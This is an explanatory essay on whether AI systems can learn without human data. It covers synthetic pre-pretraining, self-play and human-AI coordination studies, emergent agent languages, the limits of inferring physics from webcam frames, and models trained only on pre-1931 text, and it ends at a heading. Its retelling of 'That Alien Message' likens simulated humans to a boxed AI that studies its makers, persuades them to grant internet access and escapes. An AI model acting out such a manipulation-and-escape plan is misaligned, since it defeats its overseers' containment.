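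The learner never trained on anything from the outside world. Even so, as the researchers used more computation, it became better at predicting English, images, speech and music. Its error on each followed the formula

L(C) = E + A × C^(−α)

where C is the amount of computation and E, A and α are constants that the researchers fitted to the results. If α were 0.1, for example, doubling the computation would remove about 7% of the error above E. The researchers found that α was generally similar to the values for models trained directly on natural data. But E is a floor that more computation can't get below, so a similar α doesn't mean that such a learner would eventually be as good as one trained on text.

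Random programs can teach a model something about English, partly because both are full of repetition. If a novel has already mentioned Fitzwilliam several times, the letters "Fitzw" will probably continue with "illiam", and a model can predict this without knowing that Fitzwilliam is a person. But it can't predict the name the first time it appears. Cowsik and colleagues call such details contingent information, and they don't expect their method to discover it.

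The programs also have to change as the learner improves. Progress was much slower when the researchers drew them at random from a fixed distribution. *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that random programs are useful because running pure noise through one turns it into data with structure that a model can learn from, and that under certain conditions repeating the process adds more structure.

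Some human data entered the experiment indirectly. The researchers used English text and DNA sequences to choose settings such as the learning rate. They also tried several rewards before finding one that worked.

### Is the head start real?

The gains may depend partly on how well researchers set up the ordinary models they use for comparison. In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) repeated one of the experiments with grid patterns and found a similar improvement of 5.4% in perplexity. They then changed the range of the random starting values for the model's representations of words. This improved the ordinary model by 9.0%, and the patterns no longer gave an advantage.

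They also asked how a developer should use a fixed amount of computation. In their tests, using part of it to train on non-human data never gave a lower error on English than using all of it to train on English. This was true even with only 100 million tokens of text, about as much as a person encounters in childhood. Training on the same text again was better than training on brackets or grids.

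Adding non-human data to the usual training did help when the models had little text to learn from. Brackets and grid patterns both improved models trained on 50 or 100 million tokens of text, but not those trained on a billion. The models also began to forget what they had learned from the patterns as soon as they moved on to English. Mixing the patterns in throughout training prevented this but didn't clearly improve the models' English.

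Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, are more positive. They trained models with up to seven billion weights and found that training first on brackets usually improved scores on tests of reading, science and common sense, but didn't consistently improve grammar. For a model with three billion weights, it reduced the text needed by at least 21 billion tokens. The brackets seemed to help by teaching the models to find something that appeared much earlier in a text.

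The two results don't directly contradict each other, because one is mainly about error on English and the other is about test scores. But Yamaguchi and colleagues did not vary the starting weights, so some of their gain might disappear against a better ordinary model, and Stern and colleagues tested no model with more than a billion weights. For now, the safest conclusion is that non-human data can help a model with a small library of text, if there is computation to spare. Even in the most optimistic result, non-human data replaced less than half of the text.

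### The era of experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, thinks the lessons from these games apply far more widely. In April 2025 he and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, wrote a paper on what they call the "Era of Experience". They propose that AI agents learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions and keep learning for months or years, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*. The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence* adds their prediction that experience will far outgrow the supply of human data.

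A good argument for this view is that text alone can't show where its writers were wrong. A model that reads flat-Earth essays learns to continue them, but an agent that could sail west for long enough would find out that the essays were wrong. AlphaGo Zero did something like this when it learned to prefer corner moves that professionals had never considered.

Silver left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that aims to build such learners and train them in simulations. Huang and Lin, writing for the investment firm Sequoia in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, say the system will have no pretraining and will discover everything through its own experience, from basic movements to intellectual breakthroughs.

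*Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 and was valued at $5 billion when it hired the six in September. It will use Google's data centres and Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, according to *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026). But it doesn't seem to have published any technical results, and the forecasting site FutureSearch treats the first as still to come. The best evidence for Silver's approach therefore comes from the programs he worked on at DeepMind.

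Training in simulations is also in tension with Sutton's own "big world" hypothesis, that the world is far larger and more complicated than any agent in it. An agent can never store a complete picture of the world, so it has to rely on approximations and keep learning from whatever it encounters. A simulator is a program inside the same world, so it can't contain a complete picture either.

Silver and Sutton can reply that a simulator only has to teach an agent how to learn, since the agent can then keep learning in the real world. The small models that learned to experiment by watching an expert did something similar when given new causal networks. A boxed system, however, never gets to continue its learning in the real world.

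### Can an AI skip the human shortcut?

In Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás de nova aposta bilionária*, Silver compares human data to fossil fuel, which he says gave the field an amazing shortcut, and systems that learn for themselves to renewable energy. Other researchers doubt that AI needs to stop relying on human data. The Decoder notes that some at DeepMind, and many at OpenAI and Anthropic, still expect language models to advance much further.

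The strongest reason to keep the shortcut is that most tasks give a beginner no feedback. Random attempts almost never succeed at tasks that take many correct steps in a row, which is why the Minecraft model trained without videos made so little progress.

The speed of experiments matters too. If each of AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million games had been an hour-long laboratory experiment, running them one after another would have taken about 560 years. Human data can't be necessary in principle, because evolution produced intelligent animals without it, but evolution had hundreds of millions of years and the whole planet to experiment on.

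An AI can learn some things only from human data. A system could simulate water indefinitely without learning what English speakers call it or that it's polite to offer some to a guest.

Physics and engineering are harder to judge, because physical facts don't depend on anyone writing them down. But a sealed system can't observe or test the physical world, so it has to rely on a simulator. People have to write that simulator, using equations that took scientists centuries of experiments to find. An AI that learned to build bridges in it would have had a great deal of explicit teaching, even with no human data in the usual sense.

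## Could an AI that grew up without people work with them?

An AI that learned to build bridges in a simulator would still have to work with a crew. When two workers carrying beams meet on a narrow walkway, they can pass if both keep left or both keep right, but they collide if only one keeps left.

A convention works because other people follow it, although a different one would have worked just as well. An AI could discover that all drivers should keep to the same side of the road, but it couldn't work out which side from physics. Someone would have to show or tell it that drivers in Japan keep left.

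### Why cooperating is different from winning

AlphaGo Zero trained only against itself, yet it had little trouble with unfamiliar opponents. In a balanced two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, some strategy will at least break even on average against anyone, and an opponent's mistakes can only help it.

When an AI and a person work together, a mistake by the person hurts them both. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) compares a small competitive game with a small cooperative one. In the competitive game, the AI makes a move that should earn it 3 points, but the person replies badly and the AI gets 7. In the cooperative game, the AI makes a move that should earn them both 8, but the person doesn't make the matching move and they get 1, the worst possible result.

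Coordination can fail even when the partner makes no mistake. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers without communicating. They get a prize only if they pull the same lever. The prize is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. The players have no shared names for the nine, so they can't both decide on, say, the third from the left.

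Two copies of an AI that train together will settle on one of the nine identical levers by chance and earn 1 every time. Another pair, trained separately, will probably settle on a different one. If a player from the first pair meets a player from the second, they match about one time in nine, so they earn 0.11 on average. They would have earned 0.9 by both pulling the odd lever, the only one that strangers can single out. Self-play never leads to this choice, because a player who can rely on its partner always does better with one of the other levers.

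The odd lever is a good choice only if the stranger might choose it too. Suppose the stranger pulls it with probability q and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random. The average reward is then 0.9q for the odd lever and (1 − q)/9 for each of the others. The odd lever is better when q is above 1/9.1, or about 11%.

Hu and colleagues' method, other-play, leads an AI to this choice by changing the goal of self-play to

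maximise the average of J(π, φ(π)) over all φ

Here π is the AI's strategy, J is the expected score of two players, and φ is a random relabelling that leaves the game the same, such as shuffling the nine equal levers. With this shuffling, the partner of an AI that always pulls lever 4 is equally likely to pull any of the nine, so the AI earns 0.11 on average. Pulling the odd lever still earns 0.9. Hu and colleagues argue that this is the best rule for designers who can't consult each other, though *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) describes their proof as informal.

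However, people do have labels. With ten levers in a row, many of us would pull the first. The economist Thomas Schelling asked people where they would go to meet a friend in New York if they hadn't agreed on a place, and a popular answer was Grand Central Station. An AI with a perfect map of the city but no information about people would have no reason to go there.

Hu and colleagues also tested other-play on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other limited hints. Agents trained by ordinary self-play averaged 23.97 out of 25 with their usual partners but only 2.52 with agents trained separately by the same method. For example, one agent used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", and its new partner took it to mean "play your second card". With other-play, which shuffled the colours during training, the average with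 separately trained partners rose to 15.32. It reached 22.07 when the agents also had to predict which of their cards they could play.

Twenty members of a board game club played one game with each of two agents. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with a leading self-play agent. Other-play removed some of the strange conventions without using any human games, but the researchers had to tell it that the colours were interchangeable. It also cannot find out which conventions people already use.

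### Cooking with a stranger

Carroll and colleagues built a simple version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a small kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it. The researchers designed five kitchens, some so cramped that the cooks easily bump into each other.

They recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen and used behavioural cloning on half of them to make a rough model of a human player. One agent trained with this model as its partner. Others trained only with themselves or with a population of other agents. Sixty people recruited online then each played in all five kitchens with one type of agent.

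The agent that had trained with the human model scored higher than the others in three kitchens and about the same as the best of them in the other two. In some cases, a person paired with this agent did better than two people playing together. The human model was useful even though it was crude and the researchers had to add a rule to stop it from getting stuck.

The agents trained without human data failed in recognisable ways. In one kitchen, the self-play agent used only the top pot and waited for its human partner to serve soup from it while the partner filled the bottom one. In another, where the cooks walk around a central counter, it acted as if everyone would go the same way round and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. Real people learned to work around these habits, which is probably why the agents did less badly with real people than with a simulated person.

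Carroll and colleagues considered that their results might have another explanation, which was that the human model was an erratic partner and so made the agent that trained with it cope with more situations. They thought this unlikely, but suggested training one agent on many different kitchens to see whether self-play would then be enough, which other researchers later tried.

### A champion among its own copies

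Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. Players write their orders in secret and reveal them together. A successful attack usually needs support from a neighbouring army, often an ally's, and the support order must match the attack exactly. Two allies with different plans therefore achieve nothing, even if both plans are good. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk, so they can communicate only through their moves.

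In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA without human games. They first tried it on a two-player version of Diplomacy with the same map and rules. In 26 games against top human players, its average score was 87%, or 78% after a correction for luck. So it could handle a game that often has more than 10²⁰ possible orders in a turn.

The table shows the average score of one agent playing against six copies of another. An equal share of the points among the seven players would be 14.3%. DipNet comes from *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) and learned from more than 150,000 human games. SearchBot, a stronger agent, also learned from human games. The agent in the bottom row first learned from human games, then improved through self-play.

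| One player | Against six DipNets | Against six SearchBots | Against six DORAs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | 49.4% | – | 1.1% |
| DORA | 22.8% | 11.0% | – |
| Human start, then self-play | 45.6% | 36.3% | 3.2% |

A lone DORA scored less than an equal share among SearchBots, but a lone SearchBot did far worse among DORAs. Even against the weaker DipNets, DORA scored less than half as much as SearchBot. The researchers also trained a second DORA from a different random start. One copy of either version scored only 3–8% against six copies of the other, much like players from two pairs that have settled on different levers.

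These opponents were programs that had learned from people, not people. But given the two-player result, a general lack of skill probably doesn't explain DORA's trouble. Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that DORA learned to play very well in a style that other players don't share.

### Staying close to human play

The bottom row of the table shows that starting from human games helps a lot. Self-play can still drift away from human conventions after such a start, so most of the same team looked for a way to hold it in place. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent called Diplodocus, which tries to maximise

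u(π) − λ × D(π, τ)

Here u(π) is the expected reward from strategy π, and τ is a strategy that the researchers trained to imitate human games. D measures how far the agent strays from τ, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The measure is

D(π, τ) = Σₐ π(a) log(π(a) / τ(a))

It is zero if the two strategies are the same and grows large if the agent often does things that people hardly ever do. If Q(a) is the value of action a, and we treat these values as fixed, the best strategy is

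π(a) ∝ τ(a) × e^(Q(a)/λ)

As an invented example, suppose people choose plan A 90% of the time and plan B 10%. If both plans are equally good, the agent also chooses A 90% of the time, whatever the value of λ. Ordinary self-play can't match people's choices this way in the lever game. If B is worth 0.1 more than A and λ is 0.1, the agent chooses B 23% of the time. If λ is 0.01, it chooses B more than 99.9% of the time. So the agent follows human habits unless another plan is sufficiently better.

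People differ in how closely they stick to habits, so the researchers drew λ from a range of values when they simulated the players. Diplodocus itself used a low λ, so it searched harder for good moves while expecting the others to play like people.

The researchers tested two versions in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one AI and six people, and all the players were anonymous. Both versions had higher average scores than every person who played more than two games. They came first and third in a rating that accounts for opponents' strength.

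### Varied partners and varied kitchens

Human games clearly helped in Diplomacy, but their value in Overcooked soon became less clear. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained 32 agents by self-play from different random starts and saved each one untrained, half-trained and fully trained. They then trained a new agent to cooperate with all 96 saved versions, which had different conventions because of their different starts and stood in for players ranging from beginners to experts. These partners never changed, so the new agent had to adapt to them.

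In a study with 114 people, this agent scored higher than one trained with a human model, and people preferred it as a partner. Training with partners of varied skill was especially important. When the agent was trained without the less skilled partners, it delivered 4.7 soups with a simulated person instead of 10.6.

The comparison puts human data at a slight disadvantage, because the rival agent's human model learned from only half of five games per kitchen. Strouse and colleagues also used a simulated person, among other test partners, to help choose agents for the study. Still, their agent trained without a human partner and cooperated well with people. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) reports a similar success in one kitchen. Of the four agents tested there, only the one trained on deliberately different conventions beat the average score people got with an expert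 human partner.

Varied practice partners may still all have the same goal. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who dislikes onions and wants to make tomato soup. An agent trained by Strouse's method put onions in with the tomatoes anyway, which made the soup worthless. Its practice partners had different habits, but all were trying to maximise the game's score. To help this person, the agent would have had to infer a goal that none of its partners had.

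Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, ran the experiment that Carroll's team had suggested. They trained an agent only with itself but kept changing the kitchen, using a program that could generate about 10¹⁷ layouts. A habit such as "go to the third square from the left" is useless when the pot moves, so the agent had to learn something more general about cooking together.

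Eighty people played with the agents in two kitchens that Jha's agent had never seen. It scored higher than Strouse's method but lower than E3T, which had trained in those kitchens. E3T also uses no human data, and it adds randomness to the partner. People still gave Jha's agent the highest ratings. It bumped into them less often, and the researchers think that getting out of the way may have lowered its score. On 100 new layouts, agents that had trained in a single kitchen scored no points.

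Changing the kitchen doesn't always prevent private conventions. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) placed two agents on a small grid where both had to go to the same one of two goals. Agents trained by Jha's method coped with new goal positions but did much worse with new partners. Zhang and colleagues therefore varied both the partners and the environments, and also trained their agent to predict what would happen next, which requires some idea of what the partner will do.

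With new partners and new goal positions, their agent scored about twice as much as Jha's. It also got the best scores in Overcooked in a study with 73 people, who rated it the most adaptable of the six agents. The study didn't include E3T or an agent trained with a model of people, so we can't tell from it whether human data would have helped further. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) also varies both partners and kitchens, and reports good results with real people in kitchens its agent had not seen.

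### Does this work outside a small kitchen?

These experiments show that an AI can learn to be a flexible partner without human data. They also make Carroll's other explanation look more plausible than it did in 2019, namely that some of the benefit of training with a human model may have come from practising with an unpredictable partner.

But being flexible is very easy in Overcooked. Both players can see the whole kitchen, each has only six possible actions, and a game lasts long enough to recover from a collision. There are also few conventions to discover. If a task has three independent conventions with two options each, there are eight combinations, and 32 random partners will probably cover most of them. With thirty such conventions, there are about a billion combinations, far more than 32 partners could cover.

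An adaptable agent wouldn't have to practise every convention, because it could learn its partner's conventions one at a time. To do this, it needs to see what its partner is doing and be able to make some mistakes without failing. In the card game Hanabi, players can't see their own cards, and three mistakes end the game. Hu and colleagues found that training a population of agents to play it didn't help them cooperate with partners they hadn't trained with.

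In 2022, Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that methods without human data had not been shown to compete with people in large cooperative games. The later successes described here don't show otherwise, because they are in Overcooked and even smaller worlds. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their agent is limited by the variety of partners and environments it trained with. For Hanabi, *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) provides human-like test partners and encourages methods that need only a little human data, which may be more realistic than using none.

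### When agents invent a language

Language has far more conventions than any kitchen does. Even a language with ten words for ten objects could pair them in 10! (about 3.6 million) equally good ways. Bakhtin and colleagues point out that agents free to send each other any messages would almost certainly not end up speaking English.

Researchers study this with simple games. In one game, an agent sees a picture and sends a string of symbols to a second agent, which has to pick out the same picture from several. Both get a reward if the second agent chooses correctly. *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (2024) explains that the messages start out random and acquire meanings only during training.

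The agents often succeed without producing anything a person can read. In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) found that agents earned nearly perfect rewards with most of the languages they invented, but that these languages were not compositional. The agents didn't build messages from parts with stable meanings, the way "red" means the same thing in "red square" and "red circle". The languages became more like human ones when the researchers restricted how the agents could communicate.

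Agents can also lack pressures that shape human speech. People use short words for common things, but *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) describes agents that, with no penalty for length, gave the most common inputs the longest messages. The survey also reports that agents, like people, tend to divide up meanings in a simple way.

People can learn a language that AI agents have invented. In *Mastering emergent language*, Mul, Bouchacourt and Bruni (2019) trained one agent to guide others around a simulated environment. By comparing its messages with what the agents saw and did, the researchers learned enough of the language to give the agents instructions in it. They could do this because they had access to the agents' world as well as their messages.

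Children have also invented a language without being taught one. Before the 1970s, deaf people in Nicaragua rarely met one another. Most used home sign, the gestures a deaf child develops with a hearing family. In 1977, a special education centre began a programme with 50 deaf children. The teachers focused on spoken Spanish, but the children signed to each other. As more children joined, their gestures grew into Nicaraguan Sign Language, which has its own grammar and had about 3,000 users by 1997.

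The children had no sign language to copy, but they started with much more than the agents did. They had human brains and bodies, years of life with their families, and home signs that often had consistent meanings and word order. They all got hungry, and many of the same things bored or amused them. They also had each other, which matters because a deaf child who can sign only with family doesn't normally develop a full language. They lacked a full language but had always lived among people, so we can learn little from them about a mind that has never met anyone.

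Even with all these advantages, the children's language was new to everyone else. Their teachers couldn't follow it. In 1986 the government asked Judy Kegl, an American linguist, for help, and she had to learn the language from the children.

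## How much can an AI infer beyond the data it was given?

Kegl could go back to the children whenever she needed another example, but an AI with a fixed set of data can learn more only by reasoning about what it already has. A well-known claim about how far such reasoning could go comes from a science fiction story.

### Three frames of a falling apple

*That Alien Message* (Yudkowsky, 2008) is a story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer best known for his warnings about AI. It is set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and physicists as good as Einstein are fairly common. The stars begin to flicker, one each second, and people recognise the pattern as binary code. After about seven weeks they have received 4,194,304 bits, which seem to form a single picture of a universe with different physics from ours. The next picture comes ten years later. By the fifth picture, the physicists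 can predict almost exactly what it will show.

People on Earth come to believe that Earth is a simulation running on the senders' computer. They think far faster than the senders, so they have plenty of time to study the senders' psychology, persuade them to provide an internet connection, and escape. They are in the position of a boxed AI. Unlike Vinge's prisoner, who knew his captors' language before he was locked in, they start with only the pictures.

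Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used what he saw very inefficiently. He claims that an ideal reasoner with a webcam would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a hypothesis by the third frame of a video of a falling apple, though it might rank Newton's theory higher. The first frame might be enough if it included a bent blade of grass.

### A weight for every explanation

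Yudkowsky's standard for ideal reasoning is Solomonoff induction, which the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. It treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about what is producing the data. A program L bits long gets a starting weight of

2^(−L)

so each extra bit halves the weight. A 10-bit program starts with a weight of 1/1,024 and a 13-bit program with 1/8,192. As data arrive, the reasoner drops every program whose output doesn't match. If both of these programs match, the shorter one is still eight times as heavy as the longer one, and its prediction of what comes next counts for eight times as much.

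The data also limit what any reasoner can learn. With n bits, a reasoner can distinguish at most 2ⁿ equally likely hypotheses, so twenty yes-or-no answers can pick out one possibility from about a million. Yudkowsky similarly says that nobody can expect one more bit to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability.

A webcam seems to provide plenty of data by this standard. A picture of 640 × 480 pixels, with 24 bits of colour per pixel, contains about 7.4 million bits. One reader who defended the story guessed that the laws of modern physics would fit into less than a kilobyte, or 8,000 bits. Another pointed out that the laws alone don't produce a picture of an apple. The program would also have to specify a camera, a planet and an apple, which could take far more bits than the physics.

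Most of the 7.4 million bits are also repetitive. Neighbouring pixels tend to have nearly the same colour, and each frame looks much like the one before. Yudkowsky acknowledges that a repetitive message holds no more information than a compressed version of it. In a 2023 reply to the story, titotal, a blogger and computational physicist, points out that we would learn almost nothing from a 400-megapixel photograph taken in a dark room with the lens cap on, despite its huge number of bits.

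### What the webcam can't see

Suppose the webcam takes 30 frames a second and someone lets go of the apple just as it takes the first. The apple has fallen about 5 mm by the second frame and 22 mm by the third. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the positions and t is the time between frames, the acceleration is

a = (x₃ − 2x₂ + x₁) / t²

This comes to about 9.8 metres per second squared, provided the AI knows the frame rate and the size of the apple. But any three positions give some value for a, so the AI can't tell from three frames whether the acceleration is constant. A few more frames would be enough to check, and titotal points out that each frame after those would add very little.

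Constant acceleration is still a long way from Newton's law of gravity. The law says that any two objects attract each other with a force

F = Gm₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. titotal notes that a video of two falling apples would look like evidence against it, because they fall side by side without moving together. If they each weigh 100 grams and are half a metre apart, the force between them is less than three trillionths of a newton. It would move each apple about a nanometre in ten seconds. (titotal's figure is a tenth of that, apparently because he forgot to divide the force by the mass of the apple.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times as hard.

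To explain the apple's fall by Newton's law of gravity, the AI would have to suppose that something out of sight is about 10²⁵ times as massive as the apple. We know this object is the Earth, but the AI could instead suppose that the ground pulls on everything equally, or that the camera is in an accelerating spaceship. Neither explanation needs an enormous hidden object.

Telling Newton's theory from Einstein's is much harder. For an object that falls a height h, the relativistic correction is of the order of

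gh/c²

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and c is the speed of light. For a fall of one metre, this is 9.8/(3 × 10⁸)², or about 1 part in 10¹⁶. The two theories therefore disagree about where the apple is by roughly 10⁻¹⁶ metres, much less than the width of a proton. If each pixel covers a millimetre, the difference is ten trillion times smaller than a pixel.

Averaging frames would not make the webcam precise enough. Random errors shrink with the square root of the number of measurements, so reducing them by a factor of 10¹³ would take about 10²⁶ frames. Recording that many at 30 frames a second would take roughly 10¹⁷ years, and the lens would also need to have no consistent distortion.

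Bayes' rule shows what this does to an ideal reasoner's opinion. If R is relativity, N is Newton's theory and D is the video, then

P(R | D) / P(N | D) = P(R) / P(N) × P(D | R) / P(D | N)

Both theories predict the same pixels, so the last fraction is practically 1 and the video leaves the odds unchanged. If the program for relativity were 20 bits longer, the odds against it would be about a million to one, however long the video was.

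Some readers doubted that relativity would be the longer program, because Einstein's equation takes only a few symbols and might seem natural to a mind that had long studied the geometry of curved spaces. titotal replied that relativity looked simple to Einstein because he already knew a lot about electricity, magnetism and light. But even if these readers are right, the preference for relativity would come from the starting weights rather than from the apple.

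People can detect an effect of this size, but they need far more precise instruments than a webcam. In 2010, physicists at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology raised one of the world's best atomic clocks 33 centimetres above another and measured that it ran faster by about 4 parts in 10¹⁷. This supports titotal's main conclusion, that intelligence can't make up for observations that don't contain the answer.

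### Thinking of a theory and having grounds for it

Yudkowsky claimed only that the AI would consider relativity. Although titotal accepts that a superintelligence might invent the equations while playing with mathematics, he objects to calling that a deduction, since a monkey at a typewriter could also produce them.

From the start, an ideal reasoner using Solomonoff induction considers every program that matches the data, so the weaker claim is true even before the reasoner sees the apple. The stronger claim, that the frames give it a reason to believe in relativity, is false, given the numbers above.

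A more interesting possibility, between these two, is that a reasoner might get relativity onto a short list of theories worth testing. Titotal's accelerating spaceship is close to where Einstein started. In 1907 he realised that someone in a closed box can't tell steady acceleration from gravity, and he built his theory on that idea. An AI that took the spaceship seriously could have made the same start, though it would have had a great many other ideas to consider.

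The list would be useful as soon as better data came in. Nineteenth-century astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit turns by about a hundredth of a degree per century more than Newton's theory predicts, a difference that general relativity explains. An AI that had already worked out general relativity would recognise the significance of that number at once, while one that hadn't might have to spend years looking for an explanation, as people did.

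titotal also played a trick on his readers. He had illustrated his essay with pictures of an apple and some grass and invited people to work out how an AI could get from them to relativity. At the end he revealed that both were computer graphics, made by software with no relativity in it. An AI inside a simulation would have to allow for the possibility that its makers had programmed only the simplest physics they needed.

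Some readers replied that even a fake apple must have been drawn by someone in a universe that allows intelligent life and computers. Most simple laws of physics may not allow these, so an ideal reasoner could use the apple's existence as evidence about that universe's laws. But it would have to work out which laws lead to life, which would take far more computing than drawing an apple.

### The problem of searching

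No computer can run Solomonoff induction in full, because no general method can tell whether a given program will eventually produce an output or run forever. Even a crude version would have far too many programs to try. There are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ different strings of 300 bits, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and 300 bits are only enough to store fewer than forty letters of ordinary text.

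A real system therefore has to find good hypotheses without trying them all. Training does this by adjusting the weights a little at a time, which is fast but can miss a simple rule that is very different from anything the model already does.

Data and computing power limit what an AI can infer in different ways. If a video contains no sign of relativity, a bigger computer won't find one. A system with a good library may have all the evidence it needs but never work out what that evidence implies. An isolated system with a large archive of human data is usually in this second situation, because it has measurements from people who looked through telescopes even though it can't use one itself.

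### A model that stops in 1930

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested testing this by seeing whether a model trained only on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity by itself, as Einstein did in 1915. The model would have Newton's theory, Riemann's geometry, the measurements of Mercury and Einstein's own early papers, so it would start with far more than three frames of an apple.

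Telling a modern model to pretend that the year is 1911 doesn't reliably remove its later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is only indirectly connected to the question (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026, *Time Machine Experiments*). Researchers therefore train vintage models from scratch on old text.

The best-known language model trained only on old text is talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford released in April 2026 (*Introducing talkie*). It has 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose the end of 1930 as the cutoff because American copyright has expired on works published by then.

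They also trained a second model with the same design and amount of computation, but on text from the modern web. The modern model did better on most standard tests. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 cut the gap by about half. The two models were similar at understanding language and handling numbers.

### Python for a reader from 1930

The programming language Python dates from 1991, so talkie's training data shouldn't describe it. Levine and colleagues tested several vintage models and their modern twins on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. They first gave each model a few other Python functions as examples, then allowed it 100 attempts at each problem.

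Allowing 100 attempts makes the test much easier, because a model with only a 1% chance of solving a problem at each attempt has a 63% chance of solving it at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Even so, the vintage models did far worse than the modern ones. All their correct answers were either single lines, such as adding two numbers, or small changes to one of the examples. The vintage models improved slowly as they got bigger.

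In one of the successes, talkie was given a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet and had to write one that decodes it. It copied the function and changed a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests that talkie understood the idea of an inverse. That is plausible, since books from before 1931 contain plenty about codes and subtraction. But changing one character is also one of the most likely things to try, so with 100 attempts talkie could have found the answer without understanding much.

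A larger set of examples helped much more. *talkie-1930-coder* fine-tuned talkie on 100,000 records of AI agents fixing software. In each of five runs, the resulting model solved between 16 and 23 of 446 problems from real programs, or 4.5% on average. A version of the modern twin fine-tuned on records from the same source solved 5.8%, according to Featherless' *talkie-web-coder*.

Both scores are low but surprisingly close. The twin had read about computers throughout its pretraining, which gave it a lead of about six problems. For an isolated system trained on old text, good demonstrations may nearly make up for the missing decades, at least for one narrow skill. But the demonstrations came indirectly from modern human data, so talkie was learning from examples in the ordinary way and didn't have to infer programming from what people knew in 1930.

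### Was the future surprising?

Researchers can also measure how well a vintage model predicts events. Levine and colleagues took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of events from the *New York Times* and calculated how surprising each was to a model trained on text from before 1931. Surprise here is the usual error, −log₂ p, summed over a description and divided by its length. It was higher for events after 1930, rose most noticeably for the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

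*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models predicted descriptions of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. One of them was the paper's own model, TypewriterLM, which was trained on text from 1700 to 1913. Vintage models predicted the descriptions less well from around the dates when their training text ended, while a modern model did about equally well across the whole period. The missing years in the training text therefore explain the vintage models' decline better than the wording of the descriptions does.

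This is still a poor measure of foresight. A model trained on text up to 1930 would give the word "Sputnik" a low probability even if it had confidently predicted artificial satellites, just as a model trained only on random programs gives a low probability to the first appearance of "Fitzwilliam". A fairer test would compare real events with invented ones that contain equally unfamiliar names.

A model can also be surprised by events within the period its training data covers if the data lacks relevant records. In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) trained a model on Chinese books written before 1840 and tested it on histories compiled later. Its surprise, relative to a modern model's, began to rise gradually for events well before 1840. Liu links this to the court records, which dominate the later part of the training data but stop in 1820. When he added some later court records to a smaller model's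 training data, the rise was about half as large.

### Letters from the future

If a vintage model describes an event from after its training data ends, it may have inferred the event, or someone may have included a later text by mistake. Such mistakes are common. Levine and colleagues found that an early version of talkie could identify Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and name several of his laws. The released version also has some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

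One cause is that libraries often date a journal by its first issue. Luo and colleagues found that TypewriterLM had learned about the American Civil Rights Act of 1964 from later volumes of a series that began before 1913. A modern introduction to an old novel can cause the same problem.

Liu had a harder time because collections of old Chinese books often give no dates. His first attempt dated each book by the first dynasty mentioned in its opening lines, which placed the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the sixth-century Liang dynasty. He asked the resulting model to continue a list of emperors' reign names that ended with the one in use in 1840, and it correctly gave the next one.

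He then sorted the books again and trained a new model, which no longer did this. But when he searched the new library for clues that his cleaning rules hadn't used, he found at least four books that were too recent, and a medical classic with 2,741 notes by an editor from 1924. His tests of the model had revealed none of this. Anyone who claims that a model made a discovery therefore has to check what was in its library, not just question the model.

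### An attempt at Einstein's problem

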